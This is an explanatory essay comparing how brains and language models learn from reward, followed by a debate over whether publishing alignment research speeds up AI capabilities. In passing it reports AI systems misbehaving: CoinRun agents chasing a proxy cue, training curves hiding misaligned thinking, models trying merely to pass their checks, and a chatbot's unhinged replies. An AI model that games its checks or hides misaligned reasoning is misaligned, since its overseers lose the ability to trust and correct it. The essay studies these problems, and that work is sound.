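| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
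| All of these visual clues hidden | About 20 | About 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did. The pictures evidently helped people guess what the game would reward before they received any reward. The time for the hardest version may be an underestimate, since many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others going.

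Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. The agent, which had no experience of the world, took about 4 million either way. That is roughly 600 times as many as people needed without the pictures, probably because people still knew that games have goals, that things fall and what arrow keys do.

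The only change that slowed the agent down was making platforms and ladders no longer look alike, which nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which treats similar-looking patches alike. Like AlphaZero, the agent got part of its prior from its architecture.

The experiment supports the view that the prior matters, but it doesn't favour either Byrnes or Zador. The fact that keys open doors isn't encoded in the genome. Dubey and colleagues note, however, that the most helpful knowledge tends to develop earliest. Infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly until about 18 months. The notion of an object could be innate, or babies could learn it quickly because they see so many objects.

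### Mice that solve one task in different ways

The people in the game experiment shared most of their prior, but small differences between individuals can also matter, especially when several strategies work equally well. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice on a task in which a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. A mouse earned a drop of water by turning a wheel in the direction that moved the pattern to the centre. Thirty reached at least 70% accuracy, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials.

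Some of these mice learned how to respond to patterns on both sides, while others learned about only one side. For example, a mouse might make one choice when it saw a pattern on the left and the opposite choice when it saw nothing there. Because each trial had at most one pattern, mice using either strategy reached similar accuracy.

A mouse's early habits predicted which strategy it would use weeks later. In the first days, before their choices depended on the patterns, many mice favoured left or right, and they later relied more on the patterns on that side. The early preferences probably came partly from a starting bias, such as a stronger paw, and partly from luck. On some trials no pattern appeared and the reward was random, so a mouse could happen to earn more water for choosing one direction.

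This closely resembles the toy model in which actions A and B earn the same reward and the more likely one becomes even more likely. Deep networks suggest how it could happen in the mice. In a two-layer network, the strength of a path from a pattern to a choice is the product of two weights, and each weight changes in proportion to the other. A path that starts slightly stronger therefore grows faster. Once it earns nearly all the available reward, little error remains to strengthen a path from the other pattern. Liebana and colleagues report that a deep network could reproduce the behaviour, while standard reinforcement learning models with fixed representations could not.

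The dopamine recordings are also consistent with this. Researchers commonly interpret dopamine as a *reward prediction error*, the reward an animal receives minus the reward it expected. Advantage plays a similar role in training a language model. In mice that relied on one side, dopamine in the outer part of the striatum responded to patterns on that side but barely to those on the other, although the mice were equally accurate on both. An ordinary prediction error would have been similar for both sides. Controlling dopamine release with light changed only some of the associations a mouse was forming, and the effects differed from those of a water reward.

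Another study of mice on a similar task traces the differences to the teaching signal. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) reports that certain dopamine neurons responded to visual cues before training, and that these responses help explain how each mouse learned. Liebana and colleagues saw no such responses on the first day, but they measured dopamine only in particular parts of the striatum, so both findings could be right.

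These experiments support the view that a learner's starting state determines which of several equally rewarded strategies it adopts. They are weaker evidence about what is innate, because a lucky run of rewards on the first day also becomes part of the prior for every later day.

### Dopamine signals that don't track reward

Dopamine can also strengthen an action simply because the animal keeps repeating it. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied mice that had to make different choices after different sounds. In the tail of the striatum, movement-related dopamine signalled an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the mouse did and what this part of its brain had predicted. The researchers manipulated the signal and found that it reinforced repeated pairings of sound and action regardless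 of their value.

A simplified version shows what such a signal can and can't do. Let h be the strength of a habit of turning left after a certain sound, and let a be 1 if the mouse turns left and 0 if it doesn't. The habit changes by

h ← h + α(a − h)

If learning from reward leads the mouse to turn left 90% of the time, h rises towards 0.9. The habit can then sustain the behaviour with less reliance on reward. But if the habit alone chose the actions, the average of a would equal h, and the average change would be zero. Chance could strengthen or weaken the habit, but nothing would favour the rewarded action. This fits Greenstreet and colleagues' finding that action prediction errors cannot support learning from reward by themselves but can stabilise what an animal has already learned that way.

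Training a language model to imitate its own answers has the same property. The average update is zero if the developer uses every answer, but keeping only the right answers adds information about reward.

The experiment gives Zador some support, because a second learning rule in its own region is innate structure in a part of the brain that learns. It also fits Byrnes's view that the brain has many training signals besides reward. It counts against the assumption that all lasting habits formed because they were valuable.

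Dopamine also seems to respond to surprises that don't involve reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in rats learning which neutral cue would follow another, before either cue was linked to reward. The release tracked errors in predicting these cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. The closest equivalents in language models are the error in predicting the next token and the advantage, which developers normally use in separate stages of training.

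### How loosely "reinforcement learning" fits the brain

These results give grounds for objecting to the whole comparison, because calling both processes reinforcement learning could suggest a similarity that is mostly in the name. A language model usually gets one score per rollout, whereas an animal brain has many training signals, some of which do not depend on reward. The animal's rewards also change with hunger, thirst and other needs, and some of its most useful behaviour is not learned.

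Even researchers who use the comparison accept part of this. Byrnes complains that neuroscientists borrow distinctions from AI, such as the one between learners that plan with a model of the world and learners that don't, whether or not those distinctions matter in the brain. Liebana and colleagues could explain their results with reinforcement learning only after they added a deep network and several teaching signals.

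The objection is a good reason not to apply numbers from one kind of learner to the other. It is weaker against conclusions that depend only on a mechanism both share, such as one strategy's growing lead over another that earns the same reward. The comparison is therefore more useful for particular mechanisms than for whole brains and models.

### Where brains and language models differ

| | Brain | Language model |
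|---|---|---|
| Where the prior sits | At birth, in innate reactions, wiring and learning rules; later, also in everything the animal has learned | Mostly in the weights after pretraining and fine-tuning, and also in the architecture and learning rule |
| Who wrote the reward | Evolution, through the genome | Developers, who write a checker or train a reward model on people's or AI systems' judgments |
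| Prediction and reward | The brain learns from both together throughout life | Prediction comes first and reward later, although some recipes alternate between them |
| How often reward arrives | Many times a day, and often several times within one task | Usually once per rollout, which can be thousands of tokens long |
| Learning during use | Continues throughout life | The weights usually stay fixed until developers train the model again |

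The third row matters because a newborn's brainstem appears to direct attention towards faces and speech, so innate drives influence what the cortex learns to predict. Byrnes thinks that a general learner may need such guidance early on, because curiosity alone could lead it to study the shapes of clouds forever. Developers choose the text a language model reads during pretraining, and their selection may be the closest equivalent to an infant's interest in faces.

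The last row needs a small qualification, because new information in a prompt may change a language model's behaviour a great deal. But the change disappears when that information is removed, whereas a rat that becomes ill after tasting saccharin still remembers it days later.

### Lessons that carry over

Measuring only success can miss which strategy a learner is using. The mice's scores didn't show whether they had learned about one side or both, just as Geodesic's training curves didn't show whether a model was using aligned or misaligned thinking. Liebana and colleagues could tell the mice's strategies apart because they varied the patterns and looked at each side separately. Developers likewise need tests in which different strategies lead to different behaviour.

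The game experiments also show that a good prior can prevent a learner from finding something better. In another game, Dubey and colleagues showed a robot and a princess and hid rewards in the empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players never looked where the reward was, so it could not correct their assumption. A language model with a strong preference for one method can miss a better one for the same reason.

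Innate rewards and reactions can also stop serving their purpose when the world changes. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. Migration used to coincide with plant growth, but climate change has shifted when the plants grow, and the caribou still go by day length. The CoinRun agents similarly kept following a cue that had always accompanied success in the past when they ran past the coin to the end of the level.

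### Lessons that fail

Evolution resembles pretraining in that both extract patterns from a very large amount of past experience, and Zador argues that training an artificial network corresponds to evolution and individual learning combined. But evolution and pretraining differ greatly in how much they can pass on. A human genome can carry at most 0.75 gigabytes, while the 16 billion weights of Instella-MoE take up 32 gigabytes at two bytes each, and reinforcement learning starts from all of them. Pretraining has no equivalent of the genomic bottleneck to force it to pass on only general rules.

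The starting model therefore already has the concepts that the genome cannot refer to. A developer who wants to reward honesty can put the word "honesty" in a rubric, and the grading model will have learned something about it from text. The grader's idea of honesty may be wrong or easy to exploit, but the developer doesn't need anything like a Thought Assessor to locate the concept. Byrnes's problem of connecting a fixed reward to unknown concepts applies much more directly to an AI that learns from scratch.

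The fact that people stay kind is also poor evidence that a language model's good motives will survive training. People may stay kind through decades of reward partly because they continue to find friendship and approval innately rewarding. A language model gets most of its apparent kindness by imitating human text, and it gets no reward for being kind when it is trained with a program that checks mathematical answers. Byrnes argues from this difference that heavy reinforcement learning could produce ruthless AI.

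In the salt experiment, the rats' reward system was still operating when the lever appeared, so a change in the body could alter their response at once. A language model in ordinary use, however, no longer receives the reward that trained it. If its developers discover that they rewarded the wrong thing, correcting the checker won't change the model until they train it again.

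## Whether publishing this knowledge does more harm than good

If developers know what a model needs before reward can improve it, they can use that knowledge to make the model safer or simply more capable. Researchers therefore disagree about how much of this work to publish. Their dispute is part of a wider debate about *differential technology development*, the idea that people should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

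### Four kinds of knowledge

| Knowledge | Who could use it, and for what | How soon developers would find it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| How to prepare a model so that reinforcement learning works better | Anyone who trains models, to improve any skill a checker can score, including harmful ones | Soon, because it pays and many recipes are already public |
| How to give a model good dispositions beforehand | Developers, to make models safer and easier to sell; someone with worse aims could instil bad dispositions in the same way | Leading developers already do it |
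| How the brain's learning algorithm works | AI developers, to build a new and perhaps more powerful kind of learner | Unknown, though many able researchers are looking |
| How the brain's innate rewards work | Developers of brain-like AI, to give it something like compassion, or a poor copy of it | Probably late, because few researchers are looking |

AI is shortening the time some of this knowledge could stay secret. Cotton-Barratt (2026) calls designing and running experiments the most obvious fit for AI's emerging abilities in *Three types of automated alignment work*. Anthropic has already had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A rival with similar agents and a target benchmark could probably rediscover a data recipe by trial and error.

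Designing the benchmark is harder to automate, which is why Cotton-Barratt groups it with conceptual work. A good test of a model's motives might therefore take longer to rediscover than a training recipe that scores well on it.

### Why Byrnes wants the brain's rewards first

Byrnes hopes neuroscientists will work out the brain's innate rewards soon and its learning algorithm much later. In the December 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes still holds that human intelligence comes mainly from one fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than a language model. Anyone who reverse-engineered it might be able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If that happened before anyone understood the hypothalamus and brainstem, developers would not know what to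 reward to make such a system compassionate.

Neuroscientists are working in the opposite order. Byrnes's impression is that they have written many thousands of papers on how rewards change a learner, and practically none on how the brain calculates the rewards. The cortex may also be easier to understand, because its circuits are far more uniform than those of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Byrnes weighed three effects of a delay in understanding the cortex. It would give researchers more time to work on AI safety, it would make them more likely to reach AGI by another route first, and the rest of the world would change in the meantime, for instance in computer security or relations between countries. Byrnes found only the extra time for safety work a strong consideration, and it favours delay.

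*Connectomics*, the mapping of connections between neurons, could speed up one kind of knowledge more than the other. A map of the cortex would mostly record what one animal had learned, much as a file of trained weights does, and would reveal the learning algorithm only indirectly. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would show the innate circuits. Byrnes therefore supports faster progress in connectomics, even though the same microscopes can map both regions.

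This case for delay depends on Byrnes's expectation that language models will level off before they transform the world. If systems descended from them reach AGI first, withholding knowledge about the cortex will have gained little time. It may also be hard to publish knowledge about innate rewards without revealing something about the learning system. Byrnes's theory of Thought Assessors, for example, describes part of that system because it explains how innate rewards become attached to learned ideas. Byrnes sees a small chance that a full account of social instincts would include details that could speed up AGI, and in that case would try to publish everything else.

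### A reward function applied by halves

A commenter asked Byrnes whether publishing the reward function behind human social instincts could be dangerous. Someone might carelessly put it into an AI, believing that nothing else was needed, and create what the commenter called "super-hell". The commenter admitted that the word was an exaggeration, but the worry is serious. An AI that only wanted paperclips would have little reason to create minds that suffer, whereas one with a distorted version of human social drives would care about other minds and could do so in a way that leads it to make them suffer.

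Byrnes replied that developers without the published function would probably still try to make an AI care about people, using whatever methods they had, rather than choose its aims at random. Its aims would therefore bear some distorted relation to human values anyway. Byrnes would rather give those developers better tools and more understanding. On balance, Byrnes expects publication to reduce the risk of vast suffering, but accepts that reasonable people can weigh the considerations differently.

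The commenter also asked whether the knowledge would make AI more socially skilled. Byrnes thinks not, because social instincts mainly supply motives. A mechanic can understand an engine without empathizing with it, and some people who lack normal social instincts are very good at manipulating others.

Byrnes's answer is persuasive if developers would attempt human-like motives regardless, but weaker if a published formula would tempt those who would otherwise have given their system a narrow task. Such research is also normally published incomplete. In 2025 Byrnes published accounts of two social drives, one involved in both compassion and dehumanisation, and the other in both enforcing norms and seeking status. Even a faithful copy of either drive could include its unpleasant side, so the accounts are safer if they explain what could go wrong and which other drives normally restrain each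 one.

### Human feedback and the rise of chatbots

Knowledge about language models has a longer record of consequences. Much of the argument concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people's preferences supply the reward. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) revisits a 2016 essay in which Christiano, one of RLHF's inventors, had given the reasons for working on systems like this. Christiano argued that developers might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and might learn nothing on the way that made it easier to align. Christiano concluded that researchers should study how to align AI built with methods much like existing ones, which became known as *prosaic alignment*.

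Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that the programme ended up driving AI capabilities. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes a similar sequence at three companies. At OpenAI, researchers with theories about supervising very capable AI spent much of their effort applying human feedback to language models, which led to InstructGPT. Colleagues justified a related project, WebGPT, partly by arguing that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. WebGPT then supplied the question-and-answer format and, as Ngo understands it, much of the code for ChatGPT.

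Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model, Gopher. He also led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, later said of that work, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

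ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI, and Ngo concludes that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Ngo charges that people who set out to make AI safer kept finding arguments for the work that brought them money and influence, and that their colleagues seldom challenged them. Ngo does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world.

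Christiano has defended the work on two grounds, both of which Ngo quotes. He argues that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues instead of with human feedback. He also argues that holding the technique back would have created an *overhang*, a store of easy improvements that developers could later use up all at once, and that people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly. In his example, it is better for a transformative model to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a developer could quickly increase its spending tenfold from $1 billion but would struggle to do so from $10 billion.

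On the first point, Ngo endorses an earlier reply by Oliver Habryka and adds evidence from InstructGPT. OpenAI's raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. By Ngo's reading, that GPT-3 model had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Beth Barnes, another researcher, thinks the result probably makes InstructGPT look better than it is, because OpenAI had trained it to please such raters. Ngo also points to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which reportedly had no such training and sometimes produced unhinged replies.

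This evidence makes it likely that human feedback improved chatbots, but it doesn't show what would have happened without it. Christiano's baseline is a model trained on good dialogues, and OpenAI could have collected more and better dialogues if it had needed them. Without human feedback, comparable chatbots might have arrived a few months or a few years later. People also disagree partly because they mean different things by "capabilities". If human feedback mostly made a model use abilities it already had, as the elicitation theory suggests, it may have added little to what the model could do but greatly increased what people would pay for it. Companies then used that money to build larger models with new abilities.

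The overhang argument has held up less well. On the simplest view, earlier work lets people do more later, and Ngo notes that Christiano expects AI progress to compound. Researchers have also used the argument to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit the overall pace. If people defend speeding up every input this way, nothing is left to limit the pace. They usually cite the supply of chips as the remaining limit, but several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the idea that AI could improve its own software explosively without more hardware.

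In a comment on Ngo's essay, the leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI that people cannot easily check, agrees that the overhang arguments look weak but finds most of Christiano's other reasons sound. The researcher argues that present models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, that they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, and that they can help with work that has no automatic check. The researcher thinks all three could have gone much worse and that alignment research may deserve some of the credit. Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than expected but thinks most of this was luck.

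Neither the Anthropic researcher nor Ngo wants to forbid questions because the answers might improve capabilities. The Anthropic researcher thinks such limits, or secrecy, would lead to bad science, because alignment research keeps running into questions about capabilities. Ngo wants more research aimed at understanding surprising results, and less that only tests whether a method works.

### Work that money cannot hurry

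Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the argument that research is worthwhile if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks a larger gain in alignment does not necessarily make up for a smaller gain in capabilities, because some alignment work cannot be rushed.

Soares gives a toy model in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can split 900 person-years into five-year pieces and share them among many people. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them, because someone has to develop new concepts and others have to get used to them. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish all four pieces in time. If a research programme brings AGI two years closer, they can't finish any of the four, even if the programme completes the other 900 person-years of work.

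The model illustrates the point clearly, but its numbers place AGI just beyond the deadline. Losing two years would cause the slow work to fail only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. There would still be enough time if AGI were 40 years away, and the work would fail anyway if it were ten. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next fifty years, losing two years would lower the chance of success by four percentage points. That would still be a lot to give up for a convenient result, but a developer could reasonably accept it for a method that reduced the risk by more.

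Soares favours more theoretical work on agents, even though it could also speed up AI, provided the researchers take care over publishing large advances. Such work is more likely to contribute to the slow part of the problem, and few people in mainstream machine learning are waiting to apply it.

AI could also shorten the 25 years. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, doubts that current methods will work on a superintelligence but points out that an AI aligned only by such methods proved the Riemann hypothesis. A model one or two generations later might solve the theoretical problem of alignment, if current methods can keep it trustworthy enough to be given the problem. The proof shows that AI can do very hard theory quickly, but it is weaker evidence that AI can solve alignment. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis exactly, and a computer can check a proof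 of it, whereas researchers still disagree about what would count as a solution to alignment.

### Research meant for developers to adopt

Geodesic Research publishes its work because it wants developers to use it. It looks for simple changes to training data that it can test on large open models and then hand to the leading companies. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic advise it. It says working in the open lets it share every detail with researchers inside and outside those companies. The drawback is that its staff cannot see how the companies train their models.

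Geodesic Research ran the alignment pretraining experiments, which added documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training text. It says that frontier developers now use such techniques in their products. Companies also told it that they could adopt changes to midtraining more easily than changes to pretraining, because they would not have to train a model from scratch, so it has moved most of its effort to midtraining.

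Critics fear this kind of success. In a late-2026 post, Young, the Geodesic researcher, set out their reasoning without endorsing or rejecting it. They argue that poor alignment is becoming a bottleneck for capabilities, because a company gains little from an agent it cannot trust with a long task, so research that improves alignment lets companies advance faster. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) adds another of the critics' points, that better-behaved models make a *warning shot* less likely. A warning shot is an accident serious enough to persuade governments to pause AI research but small enough to survive.

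*When is AI safety research harmful* makes the argument more precise. The people who decide whether to release an AI would not bear all the harm of a disaster, so they will accept more risk than society should. For example, a company might release a system when it puts the risk of catastrophe below 10%, while the public would accept only 1%. Safety research that cuts the risk from 12% to 8% then leads to a release that everyone else should oppose. If the company would have released the system at 12% anyway, the same research cuts the risk by a third.

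So whether publishing helps or harms depends on whether companies would otherwise wait. Halberstadt thinks too much money is at stake for them to wait, and that without good alignment methods they would use crude tricks that seemed to work and then failed disastrously in unfamiliar situations. This is a judgement about incentives rather than a finding, but it fits the history of chatbots, such as Microsoft's release of the Bing chatbot, better than the hope of a pause does. A company might still hesitate to release a system whose failures would do it far more harm than embarrassment.

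### New findings, wide use and the price of restraint

Publishing a method speeds up AI most when the leading developers don't already know it. Human feedback was new when OpenAI's researchers applied it to language models, but they already worked at the leading companies, so keeping the papers secret would not have kept the method from OpenAI. Secrecy might not have kept the idea from rivals for long either. When Irving joined DeepMind, he could not tell his new colleagues about OpenAI's unreleased models. But according to Sebastian Mallaby, whose book Ngo quotes, Irving still started DeepMind's push into language models by telling them they should do better. The researchers could have prevented the acceleration only by not doing the work.

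Leading AI developers already know about alignment pretraining. OpenAI has tested it, and Anthropic has used related documents in training Claude. Another paper would mostly inform smaller developers and independent researchers, who could then check the companies' claims. Smaller developers are also the most likely to benefit from published methods for preparing a model for reinforcement learning, but those methods would make their models more capable rather than better aligned.

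It also matters how many developers have to use a finding for it to help. A single developer can do harm with a dangerous capability, but a safety method protects people only from the systems that use it. As a commenter on Soares's argument put it, alignment is not a vaccine that someone can give to all AI at once. This difference favours publishing safety methods and withholding dangerous ones. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues more broadly that no technical field, including alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people use its ideas.

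However, developers tend to adopt methods that are cheap or profitable, which complicates the case for wide use. Training on human feedback spread because it made chatbots better products, and it attracted investment for the same reason. Its safety benefits and its effect on the pace of AI development had largely the same cause, and secrecy would have reduced both.

Alignment pretraining, by contrast, spreads because it costs very little. The documents in OpenAI's test contained only about 0.005% as many tokens as Instella-MoE's pretraining text. But they did not significantly change how the models behaved as agents, so in that form the method offers little extra profit to companies and little extra safety to the public. If a later version did make agents trustworthy, it would offer much more of both, and the critics' argument would apply much more strongly. On present evidence, publishing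 alignment pretraining carries a small risk, which researchers should reassess if the method improves.

Withholding a discovery can hurt the researchers who made it. They get no credit for it, and anyone can claim to have made a discovery they didn't publish. A member of Alignment of Complex Systems, a Prague research group, described one case in the comments on Ngo's essay. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how to make language models more capable by giving them space to write out their thinking and software to help them act as agents. It published none of this and worked on other things. From 2023 to 2025 it had trouble keeping staff and getting funding, while a group that had pursued the same ideas would probably have grown and become better known.

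A few people keeping quiet also doesn't stop others from making the same discovery. Ngo understands that a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason in steps before it answers, more than a year before it became common, and that Janus did not publicise it for fear of speeding up AI. Other people found it anyway, so Janus delayed its spread by a year or so at best. Soares thinks even a year can matter, but no one can measure how much time Janus's silence gained.

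Ngo replies that a small group that gives credit for restraint could do better in the long run than a large one that doesn't, even if it loses members who want money or fame. The history of human feedback offers some support for this. People at each company could say that someone else would build chatbots if they didn't, but the people most likely to do so were also alignment researchers, many of whom knew one another. An agreement among a few dozen people in 2019 might have delayed chatbots significantly. As of late 2026, far too many developers know the method for such an agreement to work, and the same is probably true of alignment pretraining.

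That leaves the brain's learning algorithm as the strongest case for withholding publication. If Byrnes is right about its power, it would be new to every developer, a single developer could do harm with it, and wide use would make nobody safer. But most neuroscientists who study the cortex are not trying to build AI, and withholding their findings would mean giving up publications and careers over a danger that many of them doubt.

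### Between full publication and silence

Researchers can publish a result without explaining how to reproduce it. According to Geodesic Research, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* does not describe its methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. Withholding details lets a developer warn others or suggest a useful direction while keeping some control over the technique. But outsiders cannot check the result, and rivals still learn that the method works, which is the most valuable thing to know about it.

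Researchers can also share a finding privately with the developers most likely to need it, or with a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. Private sharing works well for a flaw that someone could exploit before companies fix it. It works less well for a general training method, because it gives the largest companies a further advantage and leaves everyone else's models no safer.

Someone who wants credit for an idea without revealing it could post a *hash*, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but the author can later release the text to prove that it existed when the hash was posted. A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested this for ideas that might accelerate AI. Another had considered it but found that showing an idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, too much work for an idea the author does not plan to pursue.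 A third noted that having an idea is only a small part of making it work. A hash could therefore establish who had an idea first, but it would not show funders how much progress the author had held back.

Publishing tests rather than training methods seems safer in many cases. A test that shows whether a model is trying to help or merely to pass its checks does not itself make the model more capable, and regulators and customers could use it as well as developers. Companies can train on a public test, though, until a good score means little. The test's designers could publish the design and some examples and keep the other questions private.

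The Anthropic researcher who answered Ngo uses a personal rule. If it would be good for every AI developer to know about a piece of work, that is evidence that its purpose is safety rather than one company's advantage. The researcher now publishes less than before because some of the work is dull, some involves company secrets, and some makes models more valuable. Publishing that last kind would mean arguing with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. A company may therefore withhold research to protect its profits or to protect the public, and outsiders cannot tell which. To counter this, the researcher favours requiring companies to spend a substantial share of their computing power on research they publish.

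Researchers often have to decide whether to publish with very little confidence that they are choosing correctly. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) quotes Holden Karnofsky, a long-time funder of such work, who puts the odds that a given effort does more good than harm at worse than 51 to 49. With odds that close, it matters that publication can't be undone. A fixed delay, with a date for reconsidering, keeps both options open. How much harm the delay does depends on the subject. Waiting a year to publish a map of the hypothalamus may do little harm, but delaying a warning about a training method already in use by a year could leave several generations of models with the fault.
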